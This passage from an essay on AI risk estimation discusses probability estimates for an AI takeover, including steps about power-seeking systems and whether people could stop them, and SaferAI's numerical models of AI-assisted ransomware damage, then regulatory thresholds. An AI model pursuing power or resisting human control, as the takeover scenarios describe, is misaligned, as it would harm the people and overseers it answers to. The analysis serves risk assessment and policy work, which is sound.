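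Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can agree on this policy even if they disagree about the risk. One who puts the risk at 2% and another who puts it at 50% can both favour slowing down if each thinks 1% would be too much.

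### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Insurers use records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to an AI takeover. Astronomers can extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and how governments will respond to it. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too weak a justification for a government to limit people's freedom.

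In their view, a good track record does not solve the problem. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person is worse than someone who always states the true probability. This assumes the forecasts are graded with the logarithmic score, a common method. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

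Their calculation depends on testing the forecaster mostly on ordinary events. If the test instead used 300 unrelated events, each with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, probably none would happen. If each event had the 1% probability the forecaster gave it, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Testing on a few hundred rare events can therefore reveal the exaggeration. But a good record on rare accidents, for example, would not show that someone can judge AI, so the lack of cases similar to AI takeover is the more serious problem.

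Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect such restrictions to increase the risk. A reader replied by asking how anyone can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk, and whether a policy shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

The reader has a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose a restriction would cut the probability of a takeover by a tenth but add half a percentage point to the probability of an equally bad outcome, perhaps by helping a less careful developer catch up. The restriction lowers the total risk only if the probability of a takeover is above 5%. Carlsmith's first estimate is barely above that, and the superforecasters' 1% is below it. Someone who distrusts both estimates has no basis for saying whether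 the restriction would help or do harm.

Another reader asked what forecasters assume about precautions when they estimate p(doom). An asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth is the same whether or not anyone prepares to deflect it, so we can estimate the danger first and decide what to do afterwards. But companies try to make AI controllable as part of making it useful, so it is hard to say what the risk would be without precautions. A low p(doom) might mean that precautions are unnecessary, or that the forecaster expects people to take them. Ranges have the same problem as single figures, unless the forecaster says which precautions they assumed for each figure.

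### Distrust is not a case for bounds

Like Ines, Narayanan and Kapoor object to numbers that nobody can justify, but their objection also applies to bounds, which need a justification too. If the forecasts contain almost no evidence, the lowest and highest forecasts are not evidence for limits on the probability, and the only range left is close to vacuous. The range from 0.00002% to 77% comes from a dozen people's replies to one report, and a thirteenth reply might have widened it.

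Someone who wants real bounds has to give reasons for each limit. For example, they might argue that the probability at step 3 is at least 5% because nobody has yet shown how to build such systems safely. If they keep the table's lowest figure for every other step, the lower end of the range rises from 1 in 80 million to 1 in 1.6 million, and readers can examine the one claim behind that change.

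A precise Bayesian can also state a probability while distrusting it, as Carlsmith did. Critics have accused him of false precision, but one commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected instead that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to the commenter like an awful lot.

An example from titotal shows that this reasoning does not work in general. A man called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, is asked for the chance that the one at Yellowstone will have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years. He says 5%, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed's ignorance was not a good reason to avoid a very low probability, and he could have made the same mistake with bounds by setting a lower bound of 1%. The commenter needed a reason to think that takeover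 is likely, and uncertainty about it does not provide one.

### What AI progress has changed

One part of Carlsmith's chain is much less uncertain than it was in 2021. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates what he meant by advanced capability, which is outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that systems meeting all the conditions of step 1 would be feasible by 2070. As of December 2026, AI agents can carry out long software projects and produce original research with little supervision, so a probability near 1 is easier to defend than a much lower one.

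If we set step 1 to 100% and leave everyone's other figures alone, their products change as follows:

| | Original product | With step 1 at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 1 in 4.5 million | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Wallace (five steps) | 1.7% | 17% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 57% |

The change is largest for people whose estimates were low mainly because they expected AI to arrive late. Wallace's estimate rises tenfold. But the highest product among the ten people who answered every step is still about two million times the lowest. Without Thorstad, that ratio falls from 108 to 42.

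Most of the width comes from steps 3 and 5, where the highest answers were 800 and 190 times the lowest, respectively. Evidence about whether alignment is hard, or whether people could stop a power-seeking system, would narrow the range far more than more evidence that powerful AI is possible. Froolow's analysis also found that step 5 was the most useful for telling low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

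The table's figures hold only if the early arrival of powerful AI leaves the probabilities of the later steps unchanged, which is doubtful. A reviewer who pictured such systems arriving in the 2060s may have expected forty years of safety research to come first. Arrival in the 2020s could raise that reviewer's figure for step 3, or lower it if people learn to control these systems by working with them. Only the reviewers can say how their figures would change, so an analyst who updates the chain by replacing one number is guessing at their views.

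Some steps are also worded so vaguely that two people could agree on everything AI has done and still disagree about which steps have happened. At a workshop on the 2023 model, participants found "advanced capabilities" too vague and suggested replacing it with measurable skills, such as hacking or spreading propaganda. They also wondered whether money spent on defence should count towards the $1 trillion of damage in step 4.

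### Can anyone compare actions under such wide uncertainty?

A very wide range for the risk does not by itself prevent a decision. A cheap safety measure that halves the probability at step 5 and has no other effects would halve the total risk, whether that risk is 1 in 4.5 million or 77%. Apart from its cost, taking the measure is therefore better under every distribution in the credal set. The plant's extra alarm worked in the same way.

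The imagined restriction on AI development reduces the risk under some distributions and increases it under others, so imposing it can't be ranked against not imposing it, and maximality permits both. More precise figures for the risk would settle the question only if the restriction's harmful side effect were also well understood.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone their actions affect, however distant, face this problem in almost every decision. They cannot foresee many of an action's possible outcomes, so the evidence supports only very imprecise estimates of its total effects. Under maximality, they may have no impartial reason to prefer any one action to another.

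On this view, even work to prevent an AI takeover is not clearly good. An impartial altruist must also consider what humanity would do over millions of years if it survived, including how it would treat animals and any minds it created. If the credal set includes both very good and very bad futures, the expected value of preventing a takeover could be positive or negative.

The argument depends on both the imprecise estimates and maximality. The Effective Altruism Forum post that borrowed Elga's title rejected the imprecision, but someone who accepts imprecise estimates can reject maximality instead. The worst-case expectation rule can rank actions, but when the worst future is extremely bad whatever anyone does, the ranking may depend on details that nobody can estimate.

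A government usually has narrower aims. If it wants to protect its citizens over the next thirty years, it does not need to know whether the distant future will be good, and fewer unforeseen consequences matter. Its range for a measure's effect can then lie entirely on one side of zero even when DiGiovanni's does not. The restriction would still be hard to judge, because a less careful developer could catch up within those thirty years.

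One proposal is that altruists set aside the consequences they have no idea about and act on the rest. This restores many ordinary judgements, such as that it is good to save a drowning child. With AI, the answer can depend on which consequences they set aside. The restriction looks good if they leave out the rival developer but bad if they leave out the takeover instead.

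## Risk models and legal thresholds for AI misuse

Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so analysts of AI misuse have more evidence than analysts of an AI takeover, including court cases, surveys of victims and counts of criminal groups. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has used such evidence to build numerical models of misuse. Like Tom, it gives every uncertain quantity a probability distribution. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, grant that imprecise probability represents interval-valued beliefs cleanly, but they chose distributions partly because calculations with imprecise probabilities can be demanding.

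### How SaferAI builds an estimate

The method starts with a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The team's categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine of them, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In the scenario it describes most fully, a gang of about ten people breaks into a small or medium-sized company through unpatched software, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

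The average yearly damage is

number of gangs × attempts per gang × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

An attempt succeeds only if the gang completes every necessary step, nine of which are uncertain. The team first estimated all these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Each estimate has a most likely value, a low value that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

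| Quantity | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Six further steps, multiplied | 9% | 30% | 58% |
| Damage per success | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9 million |
| **Product** | $29,000 | $104 million | $16 billion |

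The team then estimates how AI changes these figures. It takes tasks of increasing difficulty from tests of AI hacking ability and asks experts what each figure would be if attackers had an AI that could do a given task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers.

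Collecting estimates from experts is slow. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security specialists. The team also did this for the ransomware scenario, to compare the model's answers with those of the human experts.

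Finally, a program fits a curve to each estimate, draws a value from every curve and multiplies the values. After 100,000 repetitions with the simulated experts, the ransomware model gave these results for average yearly damage:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| One that can do every task in the tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

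The first row describes AI that is now more than a year old. Both ranges reflect uncertainty about the average, so they do not show how much the damage might vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### The same estimates as intervals

Ines could use the simulated experts' answers without running the simulation. If she multiplied together all the 5th percentiles for the AI of late 2025, and then all the 95th percentiles, she would get a range from about $25,000 to $45 billion. The top of that range is 1.8 million times the bottom, compared with 200 times for the simulated range.

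Her range is not guaranteed to contain the truth, because all fourteen inputs would lie within their 90% limits only 23% of the time if the errors were unrelated. But if all the inputs rose and fell together perfectly, so that an expert who was too low on one was equally too low on the rest, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the product would be exactly the ends of her range, $25,000 and $45 billion. The two ranges therefore differ only because of what the simulation assumes about dependence.

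Like the plant's engineers, the experts give conditional probabilities, so the steps of an attack need not be independent. But the simulation draws the error in each estimate separately. If companies' defences are generally weaker than an expert thinks, several of that expert's figures will be too low at once, and separate draws will rarely reproduce this.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model also lacks a link between the number of gangs and the probability of success. Easier attacks should attract more gangs. Suppose there are either 5 gangs with a 2% success rate or 25 gangs with a 10% success rate, with equal probability. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, the average number of successes is 260 a year. A simulation that drew the number of gangs and the success rate independently would give an average of 180.

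Dependence can also make the true range narrower. The team based one of its estimates of attempts per gang on a record of successes. Each gang member seemed to manage three or four successful attacks a year, so a gang of ten would make about 350 attempts if one in ten succeeded, or 700 if one in twenty did. Either way, the gang would have about 35 successes. At $815,000 per success, ten such gangs would cause about $285 million in damage a year. This figure can be calculated without the nine step probabilities, but they are still necessary for estimating what AI would change.

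### What the curves and the experts add

The final range does not show the judgements behind its inputs. To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 groups and individuals who carry out ransomware attacks for larger criminal organisations. It multiplied this by the share that work in teams of ten, the share that attack companies of this size, and two further shares. It used mostly low shares to get the low figure of 1 and mostly high shares to get the high figure of 40. This is close to Ines's interval arithmetic, but the team labelled the results as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

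For quantities such as the number of gangs, the program fits a PERT curve, which has a fixed lowest and highest value and a mean of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

With this choice, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk in two of the nine scenarios. This was partly because the simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than in the estimates without AI. Suppose the estimate without AI is 2, 10 and 108 attacks, with a mean of 25, and the estimate with AI is 4, 12 and 20, with a mean of 12. The most likely number rises from 10 to 12, but the mean roughly halves because the second estimate omits the extreme case.

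The curves may also understate the risk of rare disasters. The experts estimate average damage, and an expert who pictures an ordinary attack may leave out exceptional ones. If one successful attack in a hundred destroyed a company worth $50 million, those attacks alone would add $500,000 to the average. Murray and colleagues agree that their method probably underestimates such risks, and they recommend modelling them separately.

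The program pools the experts by choosing one at random for each repetition and drawing every value from that person's curves. This avoids mixing optimists with pessimists, as Froolow's simulation of takeover did. But it still gives every expert the same weight. An advocate of bounds would publish a separate range for each expert and combine them only if somebody could justify the weights.

The estimated range depends heavily on the choice of experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. A reader who sees only "$8.8 million to $1.75 billion" can't tell that nine people with relevant experience would have given a higher range.

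The human answers had problems too. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure without AI. In a more encouraging test, the team altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer could recognise at least some wrong numbers, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine were right.

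### Bands in place of numbers

Some analysts think that AI risks are too uncertain for estimates like these and sort probabilities into broad bands. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025, in *Adapting probabilistic risk assessment for AI*. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the assessor places both the likelihood and the severity of a harm on a scale whose levels span orders of magnitude. The suggested formula for the likelihood is

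P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | it exists) × P(harm | misuse).

A probability band is a bound only if the assessor means that the probability cannot lie outside it. An assessor may instead choose a band because it contains their best guess, in which case it excludes nothing. The designer of the scale also fixes the edges of the bands in advance, whereas the ends of a bound depend on the evidence. Suppose the bands run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the evidence allows anything from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. Neither band covers this range, so an honest assessor has to report both, although together they are ten times as wide, in ratio terms, as the evidence requires.

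Multiplying bands makes this worse. In an invented case, the capability exists with probability between 10% and 100%, and the other two probabilities are each between 1% and 10%. The product lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, which covers three bands. If the form has space for only one, the assessor will probably choose the middle band, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The true probability could be ten times higher than the top of that band even though all three inputs were correct.

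Tom would object less to the middle band. If he treated the three factors as independent and log-uniform, he would give it a probability of two-thirds. But the band would then be the centre of a distribution, and the form should also include the one-third chance that the answer is outside it. Bands can still be a sensible way to collect rough judgements, as long as the assessor keeps all the bands the calculation produces.

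### Lower bounds and rankings

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. It concludes that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Modelling such links properly takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs form 10 pairs, while the fourteen in the ransomware model form 91. Each link needs its own estimate, which may be too uncertain for the link to be worth including.

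Coverage is also a problem because nine scenarios are a small part of what attackers might do with AI. The workshop's participants thought that many current results therefore work as lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can show that the risk is above a limit but not that it is below one. Jackson and colleagues therefore think that setting and enforcing thresholds may need upper bounds, while a rough or partial estimate may be enough to decide which protective measure to try first.

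Leaving out scenarios makes the total too low, but other assumptions can make it too high. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. The total is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

The workshop's most hopeful point is that two models may disagree greatly about yearly damage but agree that one measure would help more than another. In the ransomware model, suppose better backups would halve the damage per successful attack and more arrests would reduce the number of gangs by a fifth. The backups prevent more damage whether the yearly total is $25,000 or $45 billion, just as the extra alarm always made the plant safer. This doesn't show that the backups are worth their price. If they cost $20 million a year, they pay for themselves only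 if yearly damage would otherwise exceed $40 million, and both the simulated range and Ines's include totals above and below that.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest running several models and averaging them, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each model by how well it has predicted past weather. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so choosing weights would require another judgement. Publishing the separate results would at least show readers where the models disagree.

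### Testing a range against a limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit on the average yearly damage that attackers with access to an AI system may cause. As with an action threshold, a range settles the test only if it lies wholly above the limit (a fail) or wholly below it (a pass). Otherwise the result is undetermined. These are the results for the AI of late 2025 at several invented limits:

| Limit | Simulated range, $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | Ines's range, $25,000 to $45 billion |
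|---|---|---|
| $5 million | above | undetermined |
| $100 million | undetermined | undetermined |
| $2 billion | below | undetermined |
| $50 billion | below | below |

Even with a single distribution, the regulator must choose which statistic to compare with the limit. The most likely value in the simulation is $103 million. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is about $450 million. Under a $200 million limit, the system would pass on the most likely value but fail on the mean. The mean is the right figure for a limit on expected damage, but it is more sensitive to the shape of the upper tail, which the experts know least about.

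A regulator might prefer to limit the damage that AI adds to what criminals would do anyway. The analyst then has to avoid making the range for the added damage wider than the assumptions justify. Suppose the damage without AI is between $10 million and $1 billion, and AI multiplies it by a factor between 1.2 and 2. The added damage is then 20% to 100% of the original, or $2 million to $1 billion. If the analyst instead calculated the range with AI, $12 million to $2 billion, and subtracted the range without it, the result would be −$988 million to $1.99 billion. That range wrongly allows AI to reduce the damage, because the damage without AI is a repeated variable and the subtraction lets it take a different value in each range.

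### Who has to prove it

When the result is undetermined, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, the system stays off the market unless the upper end of the range is below the limit. If the regulator must show that the risk is above the limit, the developer can release the system unless the lower end is above the limit. At a limit of $100 million, the first rule would block the AI of late 2025 and the second would allow it.

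Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about the risk. A developer who bears it has a reason to pay for studies that might lower the upper bound, but also to hire experts who give low figures, so the regulator needs to check where the bounds came from. If the regulator bears the burden instead, the developer benefits from leaving the system untested, because the probability range will stay wide and the regulator will be unable to prove that the risk exceeds the legal threshold.

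This is an argument for placing the burden on developers, but with ranges as wide as Ines's, almost no system could pass a strict limit, including systems that would do little harm and might help defenders find weaknesses first. As with the worst-case expectation rule, the outcome then depends on an upper end that may be a guess. A regulator could soften the rule by allowing a limited release while the developer gathers the missing evidence, or by accepting a 95th percentile in place of a guaranteed maximum. If it accepts a percentile, it must also say which assumptions about dependence it accepts, since these account for the whole difference between $1.75 billion and $45 billion.

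### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess systemic risks, and a 2025 Code of Practice describes how they can do so. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling these risks, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define the term and that experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

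Under the Code, a developer may express an estimate in words or numbers, using a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable format. One of the Code's examples pairs a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. Ines could therefore submit her range, Tom could submit his distribution, and a third developer could give an estimate of "moderate".

The Code puts the first burden of proof on developers, who may go ahead only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. But developers set their own acceptable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. A developer with a very wide probability range can therefore comply without comparing it with a numerical limit on harm.

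Murray and colleagues note that the United States Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. None of the AI laws and company policies that Jackson and colleagues describe sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The companies' thresholds mostly concern capabilities, such as the ability to give "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

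California's Senate Bill 53 sets numerical thresholds for an event's severity but not for its probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor with a wide probability range will find "plausibly" hard to apply. If it means that the evidence does not rule the event out, almost any poorly understood system qualifies. If it means that the event has some minimum probability, the law would have to define that minimum.

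To apply this definition, an assessor would need the probability that a single event causes more than $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's ransomware figures do not provide it, because even a yearly total of $1.75 billion would consist of many hundreds of separate attacks, each costing a company a few million dollars at most. The probability depends on the rare disasters that the method leaves for separate models.
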